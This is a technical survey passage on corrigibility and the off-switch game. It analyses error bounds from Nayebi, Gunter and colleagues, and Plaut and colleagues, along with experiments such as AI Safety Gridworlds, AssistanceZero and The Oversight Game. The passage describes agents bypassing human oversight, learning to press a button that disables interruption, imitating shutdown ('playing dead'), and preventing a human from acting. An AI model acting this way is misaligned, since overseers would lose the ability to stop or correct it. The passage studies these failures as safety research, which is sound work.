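*The Oversight Game* shows how well training can work under favorable conditions. It trained one language model to decide when to ask for oversight and another to play the human. On tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, the first model asked in 99.4 percent of risky states and 3.9 percent of safe ones. Each task had two or three risky decisions among seven to ten states, mistakes carried large penalties, and the models made random moves 10 percent of the time during training, so they met many situations in which asking greatly affected the reward. By contrast, a robot at z = 3 would see a refusal about once in 740 episodes, and only if it was still waiting.

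## Published guarantees that allow for planning error

Training can produce a policy that waits in almost every situation a designer tests, but the test results alone don't guarantee a limit on how often it will bypass the human in other situations. A few researchers have proved such limits for agents that plan or learn imperfectly. None of their proofs relies on the robot's uncertainty about U, which is why the robot waits in the off-switch theorem.

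### Rewarding deference directly

The most direct approach is to pay the robot for waiting. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does this in a one-round game adapted from the one by Garber and colleagues, where human and assistant may have different information. The assistant can also send the human a message. Its goal is to maximize a weighted sum of five objectives, α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅:

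1. Deference (U₁) is +1 if the assistant waits and −1 if it bypasses the human or switches itself off.
2. Switch access (U₂) is 0 if the move leaves the off switch as likely to work as before, and falls as low as −1 if it doesn't.
3. Truthfulness (U₃) is +1 if everything the assistant tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact (U₄) is 0 if the move leaves a set of unrelated goals as achievable as before, and falls as low as −1 the more it changes them.
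5. Usefulness (U₅) is the value of the task to the human, which lies between −B and B.

The weights decrease from α₁ to α₅, and Nayebi requires the gaps between them to be wide enough that no gain in usefulness can make up for bypassing the human, lying or causing avoidable impact. An exact planner with these objectives always waits, whatever it believes about U and however well the human judges.

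For an imperfect assistant, Nayebi distinguishes two errors. The model error, ε_model, is the largest gap between the learned value of the weighted sum and its true value, over every possible history of the round. The control error, ε_ctrl, is the expected true value that the assistant's policy loses compared with the best policy. A failure occurs if the assistant bypasses the human, switches itself off, lies or causes avoidable impact. The theorem limits the probability of this:

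Pr(failure) ≤ C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model), where C = 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃

Each margin Δ is the least that the assistant loses from one kind of failure. The low-impact margin also depends on c_min, the smallest penalty U₄ can give a move that has any impact. The table uses B = 1, c_min = −1 and weights of 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01, with both errors equal to 0.001.

| Failure | Margin | Value | Bound on its probability |
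|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing or switching itself off | Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ | 1.48 | 0.3% |
| Lying | Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ | 0.28 | 1.8% |
| Avoidable impact | Δ₃ = −c_min α₄ − 2Bα₅ | 0.08 | 6.3% |
| Any of these | | C ≈ 16.7 | 8.4% |

Switch access has no row of its own, because in one round the assistant can't damage the switch without also failing to wait.

Most of the 8.4 percent comes from the impact objective. That figure assumes c_min = −1, the most favorable case, in which every impact counts as the worst possible. If the smallest penalty is −0.25, C rises to about 204 and the total bound passes 100 percent, so it no longer limits anything. The bound on bypassing stays at 0.3 percent.

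### A margin that the designer chooses

In the original off-switch game, the margin by which deferring beats bypassing the human shrinks as the robot grows confident, but Nayebi's assistant loses at least 1.48 by bypassing the human, whatever it believes about U. The designer sets the reward for waiting, which doesn't depend on U.

In the proof, an assistant bypasses the human or switches itself off with probability p. Changing its policy so that it waits instead raises its expected true value by at least pΔ₁, where Δ₁ is the margin. The original policy was within ε_ctrl of the best one, so the rise can't be larger than ε_ctrl, and p is at most ε_ctrl/Δ₁. This has the same form as the limit p ≤ ε/m on reversals under a low average regret, except that the designer now guarantees the size of the margin.

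This short argument doesn't use the model error. Nayebi's proof converts true values into learned values and back, which adds 2ε_model each way, but the conversion is unnecessary because ε_ctrl already measures the loss in true value. The model error matters when a designer can only check how well the assistant maximizes the learned objective. In that case, the loss in true value is at most the measured loss plus 2ε_model, and the example's bound is 5 percent.

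An assistant that maximizes the learned objective exactly does even better. By the 2ε rule, it never bypasses the human if ε_model is below Δ₁/2, which is 0.74 in the example.

A very large α₁ works if the assistant measures its own deference perfectly. But α₁ also multiplies any error in a learned measure of deference, and the multiplied error can outweigh the smaller objectives. With α₁ = 100 and an error of 0.001 in U₁, the error in the weighted sum is 0.1. The bound on bypassing is then about 0.2 percent, but the bound on avoidable impact is 4 × 0.1/0.08, or 500 percent.

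### What the error bound has to cover

Nayebi's abstract describes each objective as learned to a mean-squared error of ε. The theorem requires a stronger condition, because ε_model is the largest error over all histories. Suppose a learned objective is exact except in one situation in 4,000, where it overvalues bypassing by 2. Its mean-squared error is 4/4,000 = 0.001, but its largest error is 2. This exceeds the margin of 1.48, so the assistant may bypass the human in that situation.

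The proof would work under a weaker condition because it uses only the average error under the assistant's own policy and under the corrected policies it is compared with. If the mean-squared error is 0.001 under each of these policies, the average error is at most √0.001, or about 0.032. Substituting this for ε_model raises the bound on bypassing to about 9 percent and the total bound to more than 200 percent. The designer would also need data from both kinds of policy, but an assistant that almost always waits produces very little data about bypassing.

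In the 2025 text, Nayebi suggests ways to measure the objectives in a language model, such as using the probability of a stop token to measure deference and fact-checking against retrieved documents to measure truthfulness. The February 2026 workshop version is more cautious. It presents the framework as a formal solution and warns that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

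### Obedience to a bad supervisor

Rewarding the assistant for waiting doesn't make waiting useful to the human. In one of Nayebi's examples, the action is worth −2 to the human, shutdown is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The assistant waits, tells the truth, receives approval and takes the more harmful option. An exact planner in the original game might bypass a supervisor like this or switch itself off, depending on its belief, whereas Nayebi's assistant would always offer the supervisor an off switch, even if the supervisor were the toddler in the self-driving car.

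To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes that the human stops any action she expects to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown has a non-negative value on average. The expected usefulness is then at least −BCε, where ε = ε_ctrl + 4ε_model. In the example, this allows an expected loss of up to 0.084. If usefulness averages g when the assistant commits no failure, expected usefulness is guaranteed to be non-negative when ε is at most g/((B + g)C). For g = 0.1, this limit is 0.0054, so the example's total error of 0.005 is just small enough.

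### From one round to many

Nayebi's third theorem extends the bound to T rounds. Multiple rounds add a difficulty, because if the assistant waits and the human switches it off, it loses whatever it would have earned in later rounds.

That includes the reward for deference. Suppose the human will press the switch in this round, whatever the assistant proposes, but would let the assistant keep running in every later round. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and the weights above, waiting earns 1 for deference now and, if the assistant earns no deference reward once it is off, nothing for deference later. Bypassing her forfeits that 1 but preserves later deference rewards worth 9. The other objectives are too small to change the comparison, so even an exact planner bypasses her.

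The theorem excludes such cases by requiring every margin to be larger than anything the later rounds could be worth:

Δⱼ > 2B_max γ/(1 − γ)

B_max is the largest possible reward in one round, α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. Both the 2025 text and the 2026 Nayebi workshop version contain this condition, which is very hard to meet.

No choice of weights meets this condition unless γ is below 1/11, or about 0.09. At γ = 1/11, every margin would have to exceed a fifth of B_max. The low-impact weight α₄ would therefore have to exceed a fifth of B_max, and so would α₂ and α₃, which must be larger than α₄. For Δ₁ to be large enough, α₁ would have to exceed two fifths of B_max. The four weights would then add up to more than B_max, which is impossible because B_max includes them all.

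If the discount factor γ is below 1/11, a reward two rounds away counts for less than 1 percent as much as an immediate one. With the example's weights, γ would have to be below about 0.022.

Nayebi's appendix gives a higher limit of 1/3 on the discount factor for c_min = −1, but it gets this figure by raising one weight at a time without raising the others that must stay above it. For larger discount factors, the appendix suggests clipping the rewards. If the clipping limit K is the same in every round, clipping can't satisfy the condition for discount factors of 1/2 or more, because two rewards between −K and K differ by at most 2K, and even γ = 1/2 requires a margin above 2K.

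The bound itself also weakens quickly with the number of rounds:

Pr(failure in T rounds) ≤ (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ)) × Σⱼ 1/(Δⱼ − ε₀) × (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

Here ε₀ is the right-hand side of the previous condition. The last factor grows exponentially with the number of rounds, because a violation in round 5 barely reduces the discounted total from round 0, so a policy can commit one and still be very close to optimal. Since γ is below 1/11, the factor is above 12 for two rounds and above 2.5 billion for ten. With the example's weights and errors and γ = 0.01, the bound is 14 percent for one round and above 100 percent for two.

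The theorem also bounds the gradual loss of human control, which Nayebi represents by a meter between 0 and 1. If no failure occurs, the probability that the meter ever goes above λ is at most e^(−λ²/2T), where T is the number of rounds. Over ten rounds, the probability of losing more than half of control is therefore at most 98.8 percent.

The guarantee of a benefit over many rounds fails for a simpler reason. Nayebi defines g here as the lowest expected usefulness in any round without a failure, and the permitted error is proportional to g − B. B is the highest possible usefulness, so the permitted error is zero if g equals B and negative otherwise. The clause therefore covers only an error-free assistant that achieves maximum usefulness in every round. The 2026 version keeps the clause. The problem comes from allowing immediate shutdown to be worth as much as B per round. Using shutdown's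 actual value, which is 0 in the original off-switch game, would avoid it.

Nayebi also considers how to verify an agent that someone has tampered with. No procedure can decide for every agent whether it will ever violate the safety conditions, because such a procedure could also decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops (the halting problem). Over a fixed number of steps, a verifier can simulate the agent many times and count violations. The test in the Nayebi appendix passes an agent if the estimated frequency of violations is below 1/4, although the definition of a safe agent requires a probability of zero. An agent that bypassed the human in 10 percent of runs would usually pass. A verifier needs about 4,600 runs to have a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one violation from an agent that bypasses the human once in 1,000 runs.

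### Agents that already shut down

In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that is known to shut down in one environment will still do so in a slightly different one. They don't try to give the agent a reason to shut down.

The environment is modeled as a Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the current state, picks an action and receives a reward. Some states are safe, meaning that the agent has shut down or handed over control, and it can't leave them. A policy is ε-optimal if, from every starting state, it loses less than ε compared with the best policy. An environment is (N, ε)-safe if every ε-optimal policy reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average.

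Their theorem states that if an environment is (N, ε)-safe, then any sufficiently similar environment is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided nothing in it closely resembles shutdown without being shutdown. It covers a trained policy, a truncated search or any other planner, because it concerns only how much reward the policy loses. Halving ε leaves room for the differences between the two environments. If the environments are required to be similar enough, the new tolerance can be arbitrarily close to ε and the extra delay arbitrarily close to zero.

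Similarity here means a small bisimulation distance. Two states are close if every action gives nearly the same reward in both and leads to states that are themselves close. The distance therefore reflects everything that can happen afterwards, with later events counting less.

The exception is what Gunter and colleagues call playing dead. They replace the shutdown state with an imitation where the agent earns almost nothing and has only a tiny chance, δ, of leaving at each step. If δ is 0.001, the agent stays there for about 1,000 steps on average. An observer would see the same path as before, followed by what looks like a shutdown. The new environment can be arbitrarily close to the original, but no near-optimal policy in it ever reaches true shutdown.

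In this construction, every route to the real shutdown state leads to the imitation instead, so no policy can reach real shutdown. This is more like an off switch wired to a sleep mode than an agent that chooses to deceive. The theorem rules this out by requiring every state outside the safe set to be at least a certain distance from every state inside it.

Gunter and colleagues list several other limits. The permitted change to the environment may be extremely small, and in the worst case the time needed to compute the distance grows with about the fifth power of the number of states. An agent that eventually shuts down may resist for a while first. Giving every action a 1/N chance of causing shutdown also meets the definition, but unhelpfully, because the average time to shutdown is then at most N regardless of the agent's goals.

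### Why the premise fails for a confident robot

The theorem requires every near-optimal policy to be safe in the original environment. This is reasonable for an agent that loses reward by staying on. If each step before shutdown reduces the return by 1 and there is little discounting, a policy whose return is less than 1 below optimal can delay shutdown by only about one step on average.

For an off-switch robot, the analogous premise would be that every ε-optimal policy waits for the human. Always bypassing her loses exactly the margin Δ, so the premise fails once ε is larger than Δ. That threshold is 0.083σ at z = 1 and 0.0004σ at z = 3. If the robot faces situations with z anywhere between 0 and 4, the smallest margin is about 0.000007σ, and ε would have to be at most that for the premise to hold.

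However small ε > 0 is, an ε-optimal policy that chooses at random can still sometimes bypass the human. Bypassing her with probability p reduces expected value by only pΔ, where Δ is the margin, so when ε is smaller than Δ, the policy can bypass her with any probability below ε/Δ and remain ε-optimal. The premise could therefore at best be that near-optimal policies usually wait.

Rewarding the assistant directly for waiting would help limit how often planning error leads it to bypass the human. In Nayebi's single-round game with the example weights, a policy that loses less than 0.01 relative to the optimal policy bypasses the human with a probability of at most 0.01/1.48, or about 0.7 percent, however confident the assistant is.

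A second result from Gunter and colleagues covers a fixed policy whose output changes only gradually with its input, as a trained network's does. It doesn't require the policy to be near-optimal or a reward to be defined. They represent a language model's situations as points in the space of its internal representations of text. If the model is very likely to reach shutdown in one set of situations, they bound how quickly that probability can fall as the points and the transitions between them shift slightly.

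This result suits an amortized policy because it holds whether or not the policy ever calculated a value. A designer would measure how often the policy waits when given test inputs, then use the theorem to cover deployment inputs close to them. The theorem doesn't cover unfamiliar kinds of requests, and it can't be used to detect that waiting was a mistake to begin with.

### Asking a mentor about unfamiliar situations

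An agent could ask for help with unfamiliar requests without calculating whether asking is worth it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that a learner can avoid disaster this way under certain conditions. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of all the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it altogether. The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

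Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round makes this a much stricter standard than low average loss. Suppose an agent runs for 10,000 rounds with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in each. Its average loss is small, but its chance of surviving every round is about 2 × 10^(−44). To keep the total risk near 1 percent, it has to reduce the risk per round to about one in a million. Ordinary learning guarantees only ensure that the average regret per round approaches zero, while Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

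Trial and error can't achieve this, because the agent may not survive its first mistake. Earlier work often had the agent assess risk by Bayesian inference, which needs a prior that includes the true environment and a practical way to update it. Neth doubts that an off-switch robot will have either. Plaut and colleagues instead assume what they call local generalization, which means that if two inputs are similar, the mentor's action for one is nearly as safe for the other as her correct action there. The loss in safety is at most L times the distance between the inputs. If L is 0.01 and the nearest input that the agent has asked about is 0.1 away, copying the mentor's earlier action adds at most 0.001 to the risk.

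The agent never sees the payoffs, since nobody observes the probability of a disaster that didn't happen. It also doesn't need to know L. It learns only from the mentor's demonstrations, so the guarantee holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies the assumption.

Local generalization isn't sufficient on its own. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. Their positive result also assumes a limit on how complicated the mentor's behavior can be. One version requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which measures how many mistakes an adversary could force on a learner. This excludes even the simple rule of approving anything above an unknown cutoff. Another version covers that rule by also assuming that the inputs aren't chosen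 too precisely. In both versions, the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks approach zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments where an action can permanently change what happens later. It proves that the agent's regret and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of rounds, even with infinitely many possible states and no resets.

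An agent like this asks about what it hasn't learned yet, whether or not it expects the action to be good, so it doesn't have to compare two nearly equal values. However, the guarantee assumes that the agent runs the learning algorithm correctly. If the agent mistakes a new situation for a familiar one, it may not ask, and the theorems have no error term for this mistake.

The agent's questions also become rare by design, because it should eventually act alone in situations it has learned to handle. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot always lets a rational human decide. A mentor's demonstrations could teach the agent to leave the switch alone, but the model contains no separate switch and doesn't guarantee that one will keep working. The agent is also held only to the mentor's own standard of performance, so an agent that learns from a careless mentor may be no safer than the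 mentor.

### What the guarantees assume

| | Imperfection allowed | What has to be true | Why the agent defers or shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nayebi | Small errors in the learned objectives and in planning | The errors are small in every possible history, and later rewards count for very little | It earns a reward for waiting |
| Gunter and colleagues, near-optimal policies | A small loss of reward compared with the best policy | Every near-optimal policy shuts down in a similar environment, and nothing else resembles shutdown | Staying on loses too much reward |
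| Plaut and colleagues | No knowledge of the payoffs and an imperfect mentor | The mentor's behavior is learnable and carries over to similar inputs | It hasn't yet learned what the mentor would do |

The first two guarantees use a limit on lost reward to limit unsafe behavior, so they require safe policies to earn sufficiently more reward than unsafe ones. Nayebi creates this gap by choosing the weights, while Gunter and colleagues assume it. Uncertainty about U can't create the gap for a confident robot.

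Plaut and colleagues' guarantee requires no such difference, but it requires a mentor who is available for every unfamiliar input. In the off-switch game, a human who can recognize a bad action can prevent harm without knowing what the robot should do instead. A mentor has to demonstrate an acceptable action, which is harder for tasks that the human can judge but can't perform herself.

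## Experiments with trained assistants and interruptible agents

A direct test of the off-switch theorem under approximate planning would need a human who can stop the agent, an agent that is unsure what the human wants and chooses actions by a trained or approximate method, and an exact solution to compare those choices with.

Five experiments have some of the four ingredients, but none has all of them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike and colleagues, 2017) includes an off-switch task, and Mikulik and colleagues compared trained agents with optimal ones. *AssistanceZero* and *The Oversight Game* trained assistants to work with a human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) contains the simulation closest to the original game.

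| | Off switch | Uncertain objective | Trained agent | Exact solution for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch gridworld | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mikulik and colleagues | No | Yes, unknown payoffs | Yes | Yes |
| *AssistanceZero* | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| *The Oversight Game* | Only if the agent asks | No | Yes | Only labels for risky steps |
| Benavoli and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only the belief comes from data | Nearly |

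### Learning to ignore interruptions

If interruptions lower an agent's reward during training, the agent may learn to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked which learning rules don't have this problem. Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of each action from experience. After every step, Q-learning moves its estimate toward the reward plus the value of the best next action. Sarsa uses the value of the next action the agent actually took. An interruption forces an action on the agent, so it lowers Sarsa's estimates but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in this sense and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

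In the gridworld task, an agent walks down a corridor to a goal, and in half of the episodes an interruption stops it before it gets there. A button off the direct route disables the interruption. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 50, an interrupted episode gives 0, and the detour reduces the reward by 6. An agent that learns from what actually happens values the direct route at 25 and the detour at 44, so it presses the button. Q-learning values the direct route at 50, as if the interruption would never come, so it does not press the button.

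This works only if the training data record the interruption as a forced action. If they show the agent choosing to move forward and failing to move, Q-learning also arrives at 25 and presses the button. Leike and colleagues tested two deep reinforcement learning algorithms on a suite of safety tasks that includes this one: A2C, which learns from the actions it takes, and Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning. They concluded that neither solved the suite satisfactorily.

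The objective in this task is fixed and the interruption gives the agent no information about it, so the agent has no positive reason to accept being stopped. It leaves the button alone because the detour would lower its return by 6. By the 2ε rule, errors of more than 3 in each estimate could reverse that choice, and if the button lay on the direct route, the agent would press it. The protection also depends on the learning rule rather than the agent's goal. A tree search with an accurate model of the corridor would predict the interruptions, compare 25 with 44 and press the button.

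*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) lists four approaches, including Orseau and Armstrong's, which it classes as "indifference", and the off-switch game's, which relies on uncertainty about the objective. The paper itself follows the uncertainty approach. *The Oversight Game* is a more direct successor to the gridworlds. It uses a similar small world to test an agent on hazards that were absent from its training.

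### An assistant that has to infer the goal

*AssistanceZero* uses a simplified version of the building game Minecraft. A human builds a house from a plan, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan, so it is uncertain about the objective. The world has 1,100 positions, each holding one of ten block types, counting air. A correct placement or removal earns both players 1 point, and a wrong one loses them 1 point. The game has no off switch, so the human can undo the assistant's work but can't stop it from acting.

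The first experiments used assistants trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly toward higher reward. In these runs, a model trained to imitate real players took the human's role.

| Assistant | House built by the assistant | Human actions | House completed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | 70.8% |
| PPO | 0.0% | 203 | 71.6% |
| PPO without memory | 2.2% | 200 | 72.4% |
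| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 3.5% | 200 | 74.0% |
| The same, with extra training on correct blocks | 7.2% | 191 | 74.1% |
| *AssistanceZero* with search | 27.0% | 158 | 79.8% |
| *AssistanceZero*, network alone | 27.3% | 158 | 80.2% |

PPO can easily build a house when it knows the plan. The paper attributes PPO's failure here to a reward that is too noisy. The total reward depends on the human's actions as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess about the plan is sometimes wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points, so the assistant learns to do almost nothing.

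The corresponding policy in the off-switch game would switch itself off every time. It would never bypass the human, so it would get a perfect score on a test that counted only bypassing. A test of deference therefore has to distinguish an agent that waits for the human's decision from one that has learned not to act.

*AssistanceZero* separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. A single neural network outputs a suggested action, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the human's next action and a prediction of the plan. A tree search uses these predictions to simulate what would follow each possible action. Training then moves the network's suggestions toward the search's choices. The resulting assistant built 27 percent of the house and saved the human 42 actions.

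After training, the network did as well without the search. An amortized policy can therefore reproduce most of the benefit of the search that trained it, at least on average. This comparison can't show whether the network reproduced choices with small margins, because each measurement is uncertain by more than 1 percentage point.

In a smaller test, removing the network's memory cut the assistant's share of the house from 25 percent to about zero, because the network could no longer combine evidence from the human's earlier actions. The plan predictor tended to fit the houses it had most recently been trained on. A penalty for moving too far from its earlier predictions raised the assistant's share from 18 to 25 percent, although the error ranges overlap.

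### How it handles so many possible plans

The network predicts the probability of each block type at each position, rather than listing the roughly 10^400 possible houses. Because the reward adds up block by block, these probabilities are enough to calculate the expected reward of an immediate action.

The probabilities that individual blocks are right aren't enough to calculate the value of waiting for approval of a larger proposal. Suppose an assistant wants to build a wall of ten blocks, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, and a right block is worth 1 and a wrong one -1. The expected value of the wall is 2 however the blocks are related. If the blocks are independent, a human who could veto the whole wall would raise the value to 2.47, a gain of 0.47. If they are all right or all wrong together, because the plan either has a wall there or doesn't, her veto would raise the value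 to 6, a gain of 4.

*AssistanceZero* could recover the missing information during its search, because it predicts the plan again after each simulated human action. A simulated approval of the wall should raise the predicted probability of every block in it. But separate outputs predict the human's answer and the plan, so the two predictions may be inconsistent.

Under the normal belief, a rational human's approval at z = 1 should raise the expected value of the action from 1σ to 1.29σ. Suppose the network correctly predicts how often she will approve but then revises the value by too little. The search assigns a higher value to waiting than to bypassing only if the revision is at least 66 percent of the correct size. This threshold rises to 84 percent at z = 2 and 91 percent at z = 3.

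### Corrections, human models and a dangerous reward

The nearest thing to deference in *AssistanceZero* is learning from corrections. In one example, the assistant builds the walls too high. When the human breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant infers the right height and removes the others. Participants in a 16-person study praised this behavior and rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

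None of the measurements shows whether the assistant would let someone stop it. The corrections come after the action, take little effort and leave no lasting damage, and the assistant has no explicit option to prevent them. The paper doesn't report how often the assistant accepts a correction. Counting the human's actions measures usefulness, and a useful assistant could still bypass her when it was confident.

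The comparison of human models is more relevant to the theorem. Two of the paper's eight models chose actions purely to maximize reward. They predicted real people's actions poorly and finished about 96 percent of a house in five minutes, whereas real people finished 42 percent. The assistants trained with these two models were the least helpful when paired with other human models. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation of real players with search.

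This is a problem for anyone who wants to build an off-switch robot the same way. If the robot models the human as rational, it is guaranteed not to strictly prefer bypassing her, but it may be a worse assistant. A realistic model that includes her mistakes can remove the robot's incentive to wait for her.

In one attempt to make PPO work, *AssistanceZero* rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, to reduce the noise. According to a footnote, this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by preventing the human from acting so that it can take those actions itself. Suppose ten blocks remain and the human would place six of them. The assistant gains nothing under the shared reward by placing those six itself, but under the altered reward it could gain up to 6 points by keeping her away.

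The change brought only a small improvement, from 2.2 to 3.5 percent of the house. But it shows another way that approximate planning can undermine deference. A designer who can't train an agent on the right objective may substitute an objective that is easier to learn, and the off-switch theorem doesn't cover an agent whose payoff differs from the human's.

### Learning when to ask

*The Oversight Game* starts with a trained agent and does not retrain it. At each step the agent proposes an action, and two new policies simultaneously choose how to handle it. One chooses whether the agent acts alone or asks the human, and the other, which represents the human, chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The human can intervene only if the agent asks and she chooses to oversee, in which case she can replace the action or shut the system down. Acting alone is therefore a form of bypassing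 oversight.

The two policies share a reward that penalizes asking, overseeing and unsafe actions. The agent asks because of this reward, rather than because it is uncertain about what the human wants. The paper contrasts this with assistance games and describes its problem as deciding when to apply limited oversight.

The simpler experiment uses a 10-by-12 gridworld. The original agent learned an efficient route to a goal before the experimenters added lava in three places along it. The simulated human recognizes lava but doesn't know the way to the goal, so when she oversees, she replaces the proposed action with a random safe one. The penalty is 50 points for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If detours are ignored, asking is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of entering lava by more than 0.4 percentage points. After 2,500 rounds of training, violations had fallen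 from about 15 percent to zero. The two policies ended up intervening in about 28 percent of steps, down from about half.

The main experiment gave language models access to tools such as email and smart locks and used 144 tasks, with 30 held back for testing. Over ten training runs, the average test reward rose from about −20 to 8.4. The agent learned the selective pattern described earlier, although the share of safe steps at which it asked ranged from 0 to 19 percent between runs.

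This pattern came partly from the prompt, which told the agent to ask if a task was ambiguous, an action was risky or irreversible, or it was unsure what the user meant. Before training, the agent already asked at about 85 percent of risky steps and 40 to 50 percent of safe ones. Training nearly eliminated unsupervised action at risky steps, but its larger effect was to eliminate most of the agent's questions at safe ones.

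The options in the risky choices also differed widely in value. In the smart-lock task, a user wants to admit everyone invited to a party, but it isn't clear which email contains the guest list. Acting alone has an 80 percent chance of a 40-point penalty. Asking and overseeing together deduct 6 points, and there is a 30 percent chance that the task then halts. By the task's payoffs, asking is better by about 21 points. An agent would have to misjudge each option by more than 10 points to reverse that choice, and complete success earns only 30.

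*The Oversight Game* also proves that under a shared reward, if the agent's value rises when it acts alone instead of asking, the human's value can't fall, because the two values are the same number. This guarantee applies to the agent's true value, but a trained agent has only an estimate. By the 2ε rule, it may act alone even when doing so lowers both players' value by almost 2ε.

The paper leaves tests with real overseers to future work. Real people may not learn to oversee at the moments when the agent learns to ask. If they trusted the agent whenever it asked, it would lose points by asking without preventing any harm, and further training would teach it to stop asking.

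### Approximate beliefs in the off-switch game

The work by Mikulik and colleagues, which *Beyond Bayes-optimality* later extended, comes closest to comparing trained agents with exact planners, but its tasks contain no human. They trained networks on ten prediction tasks and the four bandit problems described earlier. They also compared the internal states of trained and optimal agents and found that one could approximately simulate the other, so the similarity extends somewhat beyond behavior. A similar study of an off-switch policy could look for an internal quantity that tracks the belief about U, which would help to show whether the policy waits for the reason the theorem gives or out of habit.

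Benavoli and colleagues do include the human, who compares pairs of options, such as risottos made with different amounts of butter, and sends the robot 30 judgments. Her judgments are noisy, so she sometimes prefers the worse of two similar options. The robot uses these judgments to estimate how much she likes each option. It can then replace her usual recipe with a new one, keep the usual one or defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues interpret a failure to defer as disabling the off switch.

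They ran 1,000 simulations, each with different preferences, and compared four ways of turning the judgments into a belief. The method that needs the least computation keeps only the most probable set of preferences. The Laplace approximation and expectation propagation both describe the remaining uncertainty with normal distributions. The method that needs the most computation samples from the full distribution without that simplification. In every case, the robot picks the option with the highest expected value.

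The robot with a single estimate never deferred. The other three methods made fairly similar decisions, and the sampling method came closest to the optimal ones. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that treating uncertainty approximately is much better than ignoring it.

The zero for the single estimate follows from the earlier proof about robots that are certain, so it doesn't test a new prediction. Benavoli and colleagues label this method a neural network, but no robot in the simulation learned a policy by playing the game. The similarity of the other three methods is more informative, but the comparison reports only how often each method led to each decision, so two methods could defer equally often but in different situations.

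A short calculation from their formulas shows how such disagreements could arise. Let m be the estimated gain from the new recipe and s the standard deviation of that estimate. The human's noise has a standard deviation of 1 for each recipe, so set t = √(s² + 2). For a positive m, the margin in favor of deferring is

Δ = (s²/t)φ(m/t) − mΦ(−m/t)

With a mean of m = 1 and a standard deviation of s = 1.4, the margin is 0.04 and the robot defers. If s is 1.2 instead, the margin is −0.03 and the robot makes the change without asking. An approximation that got the mean right but understated the standard deviation by 14 percent would reverse the decision. This would not happen if the human were rational, because any uncertainty would then favor deferring. If she makes mistakes, the robot needs a reasonably accurate measure of its own uncertainty.

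### What a direct test could measure

Exact solutions for the comparison already exist for some harder versions of the game. Dable-Heath and colleagues add a second robot and compute the equilibria, the pairs of strategies from which neither robot gains by deviating alone. Each robot can take one of two actions or ask the human, who picks the better action with probability p and the worse one otherwise.

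In one example, the robots receive the same payoffs but don't know which of two payoff tables applies. If they consider the tables equally likely, the payoffs imply that both robots ask once p is above 2/3. If they knew which table applied, asking would be worthwhile only if p were 1.

Dable-Heath and colleagues find a less intuitive result for robots that are unsure whether they are in a simple game, where each has one best action, or a game like rock-paper-scissors, where the best action depends on what the other robot does. For some beliefs about which game it is in, a robot asks the human more often as the human becomes less reliable. The robots compute these strategies rather than learn them, and Dable-Heath and colleagues leave the effect of learning to future work.

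A test of the original game needs some cases in which an exact planner bypasses the human. If the human is rational, waiting is always a best choice, so a policy that had learned only to wait would match the exact planner. The earlier example of a human who errs 1 percent of the time would provide such cases, since an exact planner switches from waiting to bypassing her at about z = 1.72. An experimenter could train a policy on many beliefs and find the value of z at which it switches.

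Here too, the average reward would hardly help to locate this point. With z spread evenly between 0 and 4, a policy that switched at 1.5 would choose wrongly about 5.5 percent of the time but lose only 0.02 percent of its average reward. The experimenter would instead have to record how often the policy waits at each value of z.

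## Language models: shutdown tests and probabilistic reasoning

Language models are the most widely used amortized policies. They output words or computer commands directly, although some write out a chain of reasoning first, which adds fresh calculation to each decision. Researchers have given them shutdown instructions during tasks, so their behavior might seem to be a natural test of the off-switch theorem.

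However, this evidence is indirect. Developers train these models to predict text, follow instructions and do well on tasks, not to maximize a value U that only the human knows. Nobody can directly read a model's belief about U or the values it assigns to waiting and bypassing. If a model interferes with its shutdown, the cause may therefore not be a mistake in an off-switch calculation, because the model may never have done one. Similarly, a model that shuts down when told to may just be following an instruction.

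### A shutdown order in the middle of a task

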